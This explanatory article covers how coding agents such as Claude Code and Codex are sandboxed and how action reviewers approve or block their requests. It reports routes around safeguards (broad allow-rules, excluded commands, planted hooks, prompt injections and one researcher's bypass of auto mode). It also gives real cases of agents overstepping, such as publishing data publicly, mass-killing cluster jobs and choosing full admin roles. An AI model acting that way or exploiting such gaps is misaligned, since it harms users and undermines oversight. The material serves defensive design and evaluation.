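In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* repeated a figure the company had reported in October 2025, an 84% fall in permission prompts in internal use. Neither publication explains how the company measured the fall, how many people the figure covers, or whether it includes prompts about new domains. Anthropic's staff may also work on projects that suit the sandbox unusually well.

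Cursor reports a smaller reduction. According to Haugland, sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since an agent can stop for reasons other than a permission prompt. Cursor also doesn't explain its method. If it compared users who had the sandbox on with users who didn't, some of the gap could come from differences in their work.

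Both companies were promoting their own products, but a large reduction in approval prompts is plausible. In the OpenAI snapshot described earlier, about 93% of Codex actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reduction for another team probably depends on how often its agents need the internet, which Haugland names as the most common reason sandboxed agents request approval. Adding the team's package registry to the allowlist in advance should reduce the number of prompts.

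Many users don't yet get this benefit. In February 2026, only a third of Cursor's requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox.

### What doesn't work inside

Some ordinary development tools fail in a sandbox. In Claude Code, many of these failures happen because programs can reach the network only through the proxy. npm, curl and Git over HTTPS use it automatically, but most database drivers and plain `ssh` don't, so they can't connect even to a host on the allowlist. Git over SSH works on Linux once the user allows the host, but it fails on macOS.

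Other tools conflict with the sandbox itself. Docker doesn't work inside it, and neither does Watchman, which the Jest test runner may use to detect changed files. On macOS, command-line tools for GitHub, Google Cloud and Terraform may fail to verify secure connections. On Linux, a sandboxed test can't directly reach a database or web server that the developer has already started on the same machine. Git merges and checkouts can fail if they need to replace a protected file.

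The sandbox may also need extra setup before it runs. Ubuntu 24.04 and later block bubblewrap by default, so an administrator has to add an exception. Inside an ordinary container, bubblewrap may not start unless the user selects a weaker mode, which Anthropic recommends only when the container already provides enough isolation.

If a tool needs only one more folder or domain, the safest fix is to add it to the policy, so the tool stays in the sandbox. Tools such as Docker need a bigger exception. Claude Code's `excludedCommands` setting lets named commands run outside the sandbox, where they have the user's full access. Anthropic recommends narrow entries, such as `docker compose *` rather than `docker *`. Even a narrow entry is risky if the command reads its instructions from a file in the workspace, as `docker compose` does, because the agent can edit that file.

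Claude Code also lets the model retry a failed command outside the sandbox, usually after a prompt or an automatic review. But a saved allow-rule that matches the command approves the retry too. Many users have a rule that allows every command starting with `python`, so on their machines a Python script that the sandbox has blocked can run again with full access and no prompt. Turning off these retries prevents this, but the developer then has to run some failed commands by hand.

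## When is a container, a virtual machine or a cloud session used instead?

Developers use a container, a virtual machine or a cloud session when nobody will be watching the agent, when the project needs tools that fail in the local sandbox, or when they don't trust the code. Each of these environments can enclose the whole agent, whereas Claude Code's built-in sandbox encloses only the agent's shell commands. They differ in how much they share with the host (the computer they run on) and how much work they take to set up.

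### What each one shares with the host

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and handles programs' system calls. Seatbelt and bubblewrap both rely on the host's kernel to refuse forbidden requests, so a program that exploits a flaw in that kernel may get past all of the sandbox's limits.

A container has the same weakness. It is a group of processes with their own files and network connections, but the host's kernel still handles their system calls. Docker, whose software made containers popular, argues that a shared kernel was fine while developers put only code they had written and reviewed into containers, because they were mainly guarding against their own bugs. A coding agent, however, runs code that nobody has reviewed. The distinction is fair, though Docker has a reason to draw it because it now promotes a stronger alternative.

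gVisor puts a second kernel, which is itself an ordinary program, between the container and the host. Docker explains that a component called the Sentry intercepts every system call and handles it with its own versions of Linux's networking, file systems and memory management. If the Sentry needs the host's kernel, for example to read from a disk, it makes a heavily restricted request of its own. Malicious code would usually have to find a flaw in the Sentry before it could attack the host's kernel.

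A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware provided by a program called a hypervisor. Code that takes full control of this kernel still has to get through the hypervisor to reach the host. A microVM is a virtual machine with most of the simulated devices removed, so it starts faster and gives an attacker less to exploit. Firecracker is a well-known example.

Anthropic says that a dedicated virtual machine provides the strongest separation. Measurements that Vaughan (2026) summarises support this. They show how many details about the host, such as the processor model or the disks' serial numbers, a program inside the sandbox could learn. The count was ten for Daytona, which uses containers, two for gVisor, and zero for E2B, which uses Firecracker microVMs. These counts are only a rough guide to security, since a program can learn such details without escaping the sandbox.

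For most users, the kernel may not be the weakest point. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp had been dependable across its products, but that a network proxy it had built itself had failed. A developer who moves an agent from a container to a virtual machine still needs to check which folders it can change, which passwords it can read and which servers it can reach.

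### Start-up time, set-up effort and compatibility

Strongly isolated environments can now start quickly. Pillar Security's *Your AI agent will run untrusted code* gives start-up times of about 90 milliseconds for Daytona's containers and about 150 for E2B's microVMs. These are second-hand figures from a security vendor for two commercial services, not results from a controlled test, but such a small difference wouldn't matter in a task that takes several minutes. A full virtual machine on a laptop starts more slowly, which is partly why Cursor's developers decided against using one.

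Copying the repository and installing its packages usually takes far longer than starting the machine. Cloudflare, which rents out container-based sandboxes, says it introduced snapshots because of this wait. A snapshot is a saved copy of a session that lets an agent resume where it left off.

Set-up effort varies more than start-up time. The ratings in this table are Anthropic's, for running Claude Code.

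| | Kernel | What the boundary encloses | Set-up effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Built-in sandbox** | The host's | Shell commands and the programs they start | Minimal on macOS, low on Linux |
| **Sandbox runtime** | The host's | The whole Claude Code process | Low |
| **Dev container** | Shared with other containers | The full development environment | Medium |
| **Custom container** | Shared with other containers | The full development environment | Medium to high |
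| **Virtual machine** | Its own | A full operating system | High |
| **Cloud session** | Its own, on Anthropic's computers | A full operating system | None, but it requires a subscription and usually a GitHub account |

A dev container is a container that VS Code or a similar editor manages. The project folder is mounted inside it, so the files stay on the host and the agent's changes to them appear there immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish example dev containers with a firewall that blocks all destinations except those on an allowlist. A team can add the configuration to its repository so that everyone gets the same environment, but this doesn't prevent anyone from running Claude Code outside the container.

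Docker Sandboxes, a free product, runs each agent in its own microVM and mounts only the project folder. Its main advantage over Claude Code's built-in sandbox is that agents can use Docker's container software inside it. Each microVM has its own copy of that software, so an agent can start a test database in a container without touching the host. Docker says the product runs agents with permission prompts off by default.

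A container or virtual machine doesn't protect the project if the user has mounted its folder as writable. The local sandboxes specifically protect Git hooks and settings files, but a plain container or virtual machine doesn't. A developer who wants both kinds of protection can run the built-in sandbox inside the container or virtual machine.

### Why Anthropic's products use different isolation

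Anthropic's May 2026 account covers three products, and each uses a different form of isolation.

The chat service claude.ai can write code and run it on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container that lasts for one session. No code runs on the user's computer, so the container mainly protects Anthropic's servers, and its customers from one another. But the agent has no permanent workspace and can't reach the user's own files.

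Claude Code needs those files to be useful, so it runs in the local sandbox described earlier and uses permission prompts. Anthropic justifies this on the grounds that the typical user is a developer who can read shell commands, knows what a deletion command does, and already installs packages from strangers several times a week. Such a user can judge the agent's requests for exceptions to the sandbox.

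Claude Cowork is an agent for general office work on a user's desktop. Most of its users can't be expected to judge a command that searches for files and deletes them, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that was always on. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folder the user has chosen and Claude's settings folder. Users can mount a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The user's saved passwords stay in the host's keychain, and the virtual machine receives a limited token for each session.

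The virtual machine takes time to start, and it also hides the programs inside it from the security software that a company normally uses to monitor employees' computers. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

The company's rule is to match the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to oversee the agent. The rule makes sense, but this ability depends on more than skill, as the paid testers who approved dangerous commands showed. When a developer leaves an agent running overnight, nobody reads its commands, so the developer's skill doesn't help. For that session, the developer needs the same kind of fixed boundary as a Cowork user.

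### Why an unattended run needs the whole agent inside

Some parts of Claude Code run outside its built-in sandbox and have few other limits. Tool servers connected as plug-ins run on the host with no restrictions, and so do command hooks, which run automatically at set points in a session. The file tools can't run arbitrary code, but only permission rules limit which files they can change.

This arrangement depends partly on someone being there to answer prompts. Suppose the agent fixing `auth.ts` decides that the fault is in a shared library in another folder. The sandbox stops shell commands from writing there, but it doesn't cover the edit tool, so Claude Code would normally ask the developer first. In bypass mode it doesn't ask, and the agent can change a library that other projects depend on. A connected database tool could likewise reach a production server that the sandbox's network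 rules would have blocked.

This is why Anthropic wants the whole process enclosed when the agent runs in bypass mode. It is less strict about auto mode, where the reviewer still checks actions and an outer boundary is an extra layer of defence. But it says the built-in sandbox alone isn't enough for a fully unattended run in either mode.

The sandbox runtime is the lightest way to enclose everything. It uses Seatbelt or bubblewrap, so it doesn't need Docker or a virtual machine. The user has to list every folder and domain that Claude Code itself needs, including its settings folder and Anthropic's servers. A session that can write to the settings folder could leave behind a hook that runs without a sandbox the next time the user starts Claude Code, so Anthropic advises blocking writes to the files that control such behaviour. Anthropic still describes the runtime as a beta research preview.

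Putting an agent in a container or virtual machine also puts its credentials there. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with Full Access in a dev container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the Codex login. It recommends this set-up only for trusted repositories. *Nono* (2026), a Help Net Security article about an open-source sandbox, similarly warns that an agent with too many permissions in a container or microVM "still holds every key it was handed".

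### A cloud session, step by step

A cloud session moves the work off the developer's machine. For example, the developer can give Claude Code the `auth.ts` job by typing `claude --cloud` and a description of the task. Anthropic's *Cloud environments* and *Claude Code on the web* describe what happens next.

First, Anthropic starts a fresh virtual machine running Ubuntu Linux, with roughly four virtual processors, 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk space. The machine clones the repository from GitHub at the developer's current branch, so the developer has to push any recent commits beforehand. Unpushed work, personal files and locally installed tools stay on the laptop. If the repository isn't on GitHub, Claude Code uploads a copy from the laptop. On macOS and Linux, it leaves out uncommitted changes to files with names that suggest passwords or keys.

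Next, the user's set-up script installs whatever the project needs. If the script finishes within about five minutes, Anthropic saves a snapshot of the disk and starts later sessions from it for about a week.

Claude Code then launches inside the machine and reads, edits and tests code as it would on a laptop. By default it can reach a long list of package registries, code hosts and cloud platforms. The user can change the list, turn network access off or allow full access. The list doesn't restrict some traffic, including requests to GitHub and to tools connected through Anthropic's servers. Claude Code can contact Anthropic's model service even when network access is off, and Anthropic warns that data may leave the machine that way.

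The developer can close the laptop in the meantime. After a few minutes without activity the machine pauses, and Anthropic may later reclaim it. The conversation is kept, but any commands that were still running are lost.

At the end, Claude pushes its changes to a branch. The developer can read them, comment on individual lines and create a pull request, which proposes adding the changes to the main code. By default, each commit links to the session's transcript, so a reviewer can look up what the agent did.

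Codex cloud works in two phases with different access. It creates a container, checks out the repository and runs the set-up script, then applies the internet policy and starts the agent (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex Cloud Environment Configuration*). If Codex has a saved container from an earlier task, it can run a maintenance script instead of the set-up script. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* recommends using the maintenance script to update packages that have changed since the container was saved. Set-up scripts have full internet access and can read any secrets the user has configured. Before the agent starts, Codex removes the secrets and, by default, turns off internet access.

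The set-up script is fixed text that a person wrote, but the agent that runs after it reads files and other material that may contain a prompt injection. By the time the agent starts, the configured secrets have been removed and there is no open connection for leaking them. Set-up still carries some risk, because the packages it installs may run their own code while the secrets and the internet are both available.

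By contrast, Anthropic's set-up script can't use the secrets stored for the session, but the agent can use them indirectly afterwards and keeps access to the default list of domains.

Working offline makes some jobs harder. In *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users complained that the agent couldn't install the packages it needed to run their tests. One of them found that the installation command had to go in the set-up script, which works for packages the developer knows about in advance. If the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another package, the default settings prevent it from downloading one. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* says users can turn on internet access, and recommends allowing only the domains and HTTP methods the task requires.

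Cursor's cloud agents have fewer restrictions than either. They run in isolated virtual machines, but Cursor's *Secrets & Network* says they have internet access by default and run every command automatically. The virtual machine protects the developer's laptop equally well in all these cases, but it doesn't stop an agent with open internet access from sending the code somewhere else.

Some projects don't suit a cloud session. Anthropic's machines run only Linux, so an agent can't build an iPhone app there. The session can create pull requests only on GitHub, and large builds may run out of memory. Companies that need more powerful machines, or want to keep the work on their own network, can use Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments*, which are in public beta. These companies have to provide the isolation, the network limits and the Git credentials themselves.

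### How a credential proxy keeps the real token outside

An agent needs permission to push code to GitHub. If the user's GitHub token were inside the virtual machine, any program there could copy it and use it later from somewhere else. A credential proxy, which is a service outside the sandbox, prevents this by adding passwords or tokens to permitted requests so the agent never holds them.

When the agent runs `git push` in a Claude Code cloud session, Git sends the request to Anthropic's proxy with a limited credential made for that purpose. The proxy verifies this credential and checks what the request would do. If the request passes, the proxy swaps the limited credential for the user's real GitHub token, which never enters the virtual machine, and forwards the request to GitHub.

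The proxy's limits on pushes have become looser. When Anthropic introduced the proxy in October 2025, it said the proxy could ensure that the agent pushed only to the configured branch, and InfoQ (2025) reported the same. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* still said that a push worked only on the session's working branch. By November, Anthropic said the proxy doesn't limit which branches a push can update. The proxy still blocks branch deletions, and it serves GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session. A team that wants to keep an agent from changing its main branch now has to set a branch protection rule on GitHub.

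Users can also bypass the proxy by accident if they add their own GitHub token to the session's environment variables. The token goes into the virtual machine unchanged, and every command the agent runs can read it.

The same method works for other services. In July, Anthropic's cloud environments had no secure place to store other keys. By November, users could save a key as a "network secret". A proxy adds the key to requests for chosen hosts after the requests leave the virtual machine. For most hosts, saving a key also allows connections that the network settings would otherwise block.

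Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a local credential proxy for Docker Sandboxes. It uses placeholders much as Claude Code's built-in sandbox does when it masks a credential. Cloudflare, Vercel and E2B offer similar proxies for their cloud sandboxes. OpenAI advises developers who build on its agent service to keep outside credentials behind a broker, because code the agent writes can read any key in its environment.

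A credential proxy prevents theft of the real token, but during the session the agent can still do anything that the token permits and the proxy doesn't block. For example, an agent following an attacker's instructions could push a harmful change to the team's repository without the attacker ever getting the token. Docker's treatment of SSH keys involves the same compromise, since programs inside the sandbox can ask the host to sign something with the key but can't copy it. The possible damage therefore still depends on how much access the user gave the token.

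Keys can also enter the sandbox when a service repeats them in its replies. Docker's proxy tries to mask user-defined secrets in these replies, but the company says it can't guarantee to catch every form. Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents* warns that signing in from inside a cloud sandbox can write credentials to the sandbox's disk.

### Should the agent run inside the sandbox or outside it?

In a Claude Code cloud session, the agent and its commands run in the same virtual machine. The alternative is to run the agent on the developer's computer and have it send its commands to a sandbox. Willison (2026) argues for this design in *External sandboxes for coding agents* and calls it an external sandbox. The agent runs outside the sandbox, but both can be on the same computer.

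He released three prototypes in November 2026 through the software company Prime Radiant. One runs Linux on a PC simulated in software, one uses Apple's container system, and one uses QEMU, a long-established program for running virtual machines. They all accept commands the same way, so a user can combine any of them with Claude Code, Codex or a smaller agent called Pi. Commands can access only the folders that the user mounts, and can't access the network unless the user starts a proxy with an allowlist. The proxy can also add API keys to requests. The simulated PC is the easiest to try, but it's 32-bit, so many current development tools probably won't run on it.

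Willison keeps the agent outside the sandbox because an agent inside can modify itself or its immediate surroundings, which leads to odd behaviour. Keeping it outside makes the boundary clear and easier to audit. He also wants protection that works with any model, because he expects many people to try smaller, cheaper models that make more mistakes and are easier to fool with prompt injection. Action reviewers belong to particular products and depend on a model's judgment.

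The argument for running the agent's loop inside the virtual machine, along with its commands, is that no outside process can then exempt a command from the sandbox's limits. Anthropic built the first version of Cowork this way. It contrasts this design with Claude Code on a laptop, where a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the limits. A persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command without them.

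When the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start, and it couldn't report what was wrong. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and kept running code inside the virtual machine. It says that this made little difference to security, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the code can reach.

Anthropic also moved Cowork's local tool servers out of the virtual machine. The servers were hard to audit there, they broke when the machine updated, and some had to communicate with programs on the host. They now run like any other software on the user's computer, and a company's administrators decide which ones to allow. This seems a bigger concession than moving the loop, because the virtual machine no longer limits what those tools can do.

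Willison's advice and Anthropic's instruction to put the whole Claude Code process inside the boundary both aim to close the same gap, although they appear to contradict each other. In Willison's demonstration, Pi starts with its built-in tools turned off, so its file edits go to the sandbox along with its commands. An agent that ran outside with its usual file tools and plug-ins still active would have the problem Anthropic warns about. Where the agent's loop runs therefore matters less than whether the agent can get anything outside the sandbox to open a file or run a command on the host.

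Another weakness of running the agent inside the sandbox is that its login for the model service must be there too, unless a proxy supplies it. Running the agent outside keeps the login out of the sandbox, but requires new software to carry commands and files across the boundary. Anthropic's experience with its own network proxy suggests that such software should be trusted less than the virtual machine itself.

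## Who decides when the agent needs something outside the sandbox?

A harness can refuse an escalation request, ask a person, follow a rule written in advance, or pass the request to an action reviewer. Claude Code now uses a reviewer by default, and Codex offers one. Reviewers interrupt people far less often than prompts do, but they have missed from under 1% to 81% of dangerous actions, depending on the test.

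### Why ordinary tasks cross the boundary

Suppose the agent fixing `auth.ts` traces the fault to a login library in the company's private package registry. It has to connect to the registry and present a credential to install a corrected version. It also has to reach a database on the company network to test the fix against realistic accounts. The developer then wants the change on a staging server, a private copy of the website for testing. The deployment command needs cloud credentials and access to machines the whole team shares.

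Each of these steps is part of the job, but a sandbox with an empty allowlist blocks them all. Most real requests are more routine than these. Trębacz and colleagues write that the actions needing approval in Codex are often "mundane network calls or simple python scripts".

Granting the access isn't always safe either, because the agent may be able to upload source code over a connection meant for downloading packages, and a credential for the staging server may also work in production.

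### Refusing, asking and permitting in advance

The simplest option is to refuse automatically, so the session never waits for an answer. Under Codex's `never` policy, the agent can do only what the sandbox allows. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode denies almost every action that would otherwise cause a prompt, unless the user has already approved it by rule. Anthropic's *Permission modes* recommends this mode for automated pipelines, where a team can list in advance what the agent may do.

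Refusing all unexpected access can stop the agent from doing its job. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tested a fixed policy that denied any access outside a list of 60 permitted kinds. None of the 340 attacks succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its programming tasks, compared with 72.94% when a model could grant exceptions. The policy was much stricter than an ordinary sandbox and blocked even writes to the repository, so refusing unexpected access would hurt Codex or Claude Code far less.

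Asking a person works badly when there are many requests, as the study of 1,053 paid testers showed, and it doesn't work at all when nobody is there. It can still help with a few chosen commands. In Claude Code, an `ask` rule for `git push` prompts the user even in auto mode. Anthropic warns that such a rule matches the command as written, so it can miss a push written another way.

Rules written in advance give instant decisions and avoid approval fatigue, but somebody has to maintain them. Every new registry, internal service or command-line tool may need an entry. In March 2026, while introducing an alternative, Anthropic called sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" for this reason. The complaint is still fair for a team whose projects change often. Anthropic reports that one customer, Garner Health, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and no longer depends on hand-maintained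 command allowlists, but it gives no figure for the work this saved.

People who maintain the rules are also tempted to make them too broad. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends precise rules, such as `cargo test`, over ones that allow every `python` or `curl` command.

A team can't turn every policy into a rule of this kind. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security instructions in CLAUDE.md, a file of project guidance that Claude Code reads, and looked for built-in controls that could enforce them. An automated classifier found a matching control for 16.6% of the instructions, but that figure was too high, because only about 35% of its matches agreed with human labels. For example, a permission rule can block a particular file, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what the file contains.

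| | Claude Code | Codex | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refuse** | `dontAsk` mode | `never` policy | Blocks work that the user wanted |
| **Ask a person** | Manual mode, `ask` rules | `on-request` policy | Somebody has to be present and paying attention |
| **Permit by rule** | Allow rules, approved domains | Command rules, extra writable folders | Narrow rules need upkeep, and broad ones permit too much |
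| **Ask a reviewer** | Auto mode | Auto-review | The reviewer can be wrong |

### How Codex's Auto-review handles a request

Suppose the agent is working in Codex with Auto-review on. It tries to install the login library, but the command fails because the sandbox has no network access. The agent requests permission to run the command outside the sandbox. Codex sends the request to a second Codex agent instead of prompting the developer. The second agent's only job is to approve or deny the request.

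This reviewer receives the exact action and a condensed record of the session. The record includes the user's messages, the progress updates the main agent has shown the user, and relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up with read-only commands, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

The reviewer considers what the user wanted, the environment, a written security policy and the likely effect of the action. It may approve something risky if the user explicitly asked for it. Under the policy, it must stop actions such as sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, weakening security settings in a lasting way, and causing irreversible damage. OpenAI publishes the policy with Codex's source code, and users and companies can adapt it.

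According to Trębacz and colleagues, a separate agent makes the decision because OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete tasks, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. In April 2026, this reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting, though more powerful models did better in OpenAI's evaluations.

If the reviewer approves the installation, the command runs. If it denies the request, Codex gives the main agent the reason and tells it not to try to get the same result another way. The agent must either find a substantially safer method or stop and ask the user. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn.

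After a denial, the user can run `/approve` to allow one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry and takes the user's approval into account, but it can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

Auto-review handles only requests that would otherwise go to a person. These include commands that need to leave the sandbox, blocked network connections, edits outside the writable folders, some calls to connected tools, and browser visits to new websites. It doesn't review anything the sandbox already permits, so an agent can delete the wrong source files in the workspace without triggering a review. Requests to control desktop applications still go to the user.

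### How Claude Code's auto mode handles an action

Auto mode covers more of the agent's work, because it doesn't assume that a sandbox is on. By November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Anthropic describes a fixed order of checks:

1. The harness applies the user's rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an `ask` rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for `npm test`, lets the command run. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as one for every `python` command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the review.
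2. Read-only actions and edits inside the workspace go ahead, with exceptions for protected files and for the first time the agent reads outside the workspace.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to connected tools.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file and the agent's tool calls, except simple reads and searches. It doesn't receive tool outputs or the agent's explanations of its actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It removed the outputs because an attacker's text usually enters a session through them.

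The biggest difference between the two reviewers is that Codex's reads the agent's explanations and tool outputs, and Anthropic's doesn't. If the agent wants to cancel job 123, the Codex reviewer can check the earlier output to see where that number came from. Anthropic's reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. But reading outputs also gives an attacker who plants text in a web page a more direct way to influence the Codex reviewer. Anthropic found that including explanations and outputs made its reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. The reviewer caught the most when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

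Tool outputs still reach the main agent, so a separate check scans them for injected instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads anything suspicious.

The version that Anthropic described in March decided in two stages. A fast filter first gave a yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flagged the action, the model examined the same information again and reasoned before deciding. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. To let the agent keep working, Anthropic accepted a rise in the share of real overeager actions that got through, from 6.6% to 17%.

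The reviewer's default rules block production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and many other actions. A user can override most of these blocks by naming the exact action. According to Anthropic, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to force-push (overwrite a branch's history on the server), but "force-push this branch" does. A few blocks remain even when the user names the action, including the one on sending private data to outsiders.

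Developers can also add limits in conversation. If a developer writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes until the developer lifts the restriction. The reviewer rereads the conversation to find that instruction, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. A deny rule stays in force even after the conversation is condensed.

After a block, the agent receives a reason, usually just the name of the rule, and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in the session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A scripted run may have nobody to ask. Anthropic wrote in March that Claude Code would end such a run, but by November its documentation said that the agent keeps working without the blocked action. A developer who wants repeated blocks to end an unattended run therefore has to set that up separately.

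Auto mode can also make the sandbox's network limit more flexible. The agent lists the hosts that a sandboxed command needs, and the reviewer judges the list together with the command. If the reviewer approves, Claude Code allows access to those hosts for that command only, so the team doesn't have to add every host to a permanent allowlist.

### How 720 interruptions became three

Trębacz and colleagues compare the 10,000 actions in the snapshot mentioned earlier with what manual approval would have required.

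| | Manual approval | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| **Ran inside the sandbox** | 9,280 | 9,280 |
| **Went straight to a person** | 720 | 0 |
| **Reviewer approved** | – | 713 |
| **Reviewer denied, and the agent found a safer way** | – | 4 |
| **Reviewer denied, and the agent asked the user** | – | 3 |
| **Total stops for a person** | **720** | **3** |

With Auto-review, Codex stopped about once every 3,300 actions, whereas with manual approval it would have stopped about once every 14. That is about 240 times fewer stops, which OpenAI rounds to "roughly 200x".

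The exact ratio isn't reliable, because it depends on only three events. Two more stops would have reduced it to 144. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and says the proportions vary with the work and the sandbox settings. Even so, cutting stops by a factor of 100 would turn a session that needs constant attention into one a developer can leave alone for hours.

The ratio also doesn't measure safety, since a reviewer that approved all 720 requests would have caused no stops. OpenAI tested the reviewer on a separate sample of requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. This shows that the reviewer rarely blocks requests users would approve, but users approve some requests without reading them, so their approval doesn't prove that a request was safe.

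If many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox first, for example by adding a scratch folder or a neighbouring repository that the agent regularly uses.

### Three actions that auto mode stopped at Anthropic

Anthropic describes three cases from its staff's use of auto mode. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, during a long session, it tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of containers on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, a user asked it to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

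In each case, the reviewer blocked the action, and Claude found a safer method or asked the user.

A strict network allowlist might have prevented the first incident, unless the team also used that site for its ordinary work. It would have helped little with the other two, because an agent that manages cluster jobs needs to connect to the cluster, and one that sets up cloud roles needs permission to do so. In both cases the agent had access for a legitimate purpose and used it too broadly. A reviewer can notice this by comparing the action with the request.

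Anthropic chose these examples, and all of them are successes, so they show the kind of mistake a reviewer can catch but not how often it catches one.

### How often reviewers miss overeager actions

Anthropic's set of 52 real overeager actions is the most realistic published test. In March, Anthropic's reviewer missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

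OpenAI's reviewer did better on a different test. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. This doesn't show that Auto-review is the better product, because the companies used different cases and OpenAI had to invent its own, as dangerous actions are rare in its internal traffic.

The results are much worse when the user's instructions are vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 infrastructure tasks in which the goal was clear but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions the user had not authorised. More than a third of the changes the agent made never reached the reviewer. Among those that did, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9%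 of the permitted ones.

Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks were deliberately ambiguous. Their study dates from April, and Anthropic has since changed auto mode. But the result fits the weakness Anthropic reported, since both concern what the user has authorised. A developer who names the exact branch, server or folder gives the reviewer something definite to compare the action with.

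### How well reviewers resist attacks

OpenAI reports that Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases that tried to run an outsider's code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and tampering with data, the rate fell to 90.2%. They say Auto-review allowed most of the added cases because it judged them not serious enough to deny, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. That judgment may be right, but it means the lower figure depends partly on what counts as an attack.

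Anthropic asked Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks that got through, and Anthropic improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

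Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the hidden set also started at 12%, its new miss rate would be about 8%, since half the old misses remain (6 percentage points) and new misses add nearly two points. The improvement therefore seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to everyday use, because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses.

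Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to run a comparison with Codex. Trajectory Labs used 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times against each model.

| | With the reviewer | With no reviewer or prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code (three Claude models)** | 0% of attacks succeeded | 0.09% on average |
| **Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol)** | 5.83% | 19.03% |

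The table gives little evidence of how well Anthropic's reviewer works, even though the results seem to favour auto mode. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without the reviewer, so it had almost nothing left to stop. The evidence for Auto-review is better, because far fewer attacks succeeded with it on than in Full Access. But Full Access also removes the sandbox, which may explain part of the difference.

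The comparison has other limits. Trajectory Labs tested both products through its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions, and Anthropic says the results mainly measure the underlying models. The test also used a July version of Codex. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% may not apply to the current product.

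A perfect score on one set of attacks doesn't show that auto mode can withstand other attacks. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that in August 2026 a security researcher got past auto mode in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs.

### Are sessions with a reviewer safer in practice?

Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

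Only this test measures harm in ordinary work, but it doesn't prove that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been working on riskier systems. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode, that alone would make auto mode look safer.

The result does count against the idea that replacing people with a reviewer makes everyday work much more dangerous. If the change were that dangerous, the gap would probably be in the opposite direction, unless differences in the users or the flagging hid the effect.

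### Judging what a command does instead of how it reads

*Shall We Approve?*, described earlier, also tested auto mode's design on tasks where the danger isn't in the command's text. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with auto mode and in 71.6% with no approval at all. Both the agent and the reviewer were models from other companies, so the exact figures may not apply to Claude.

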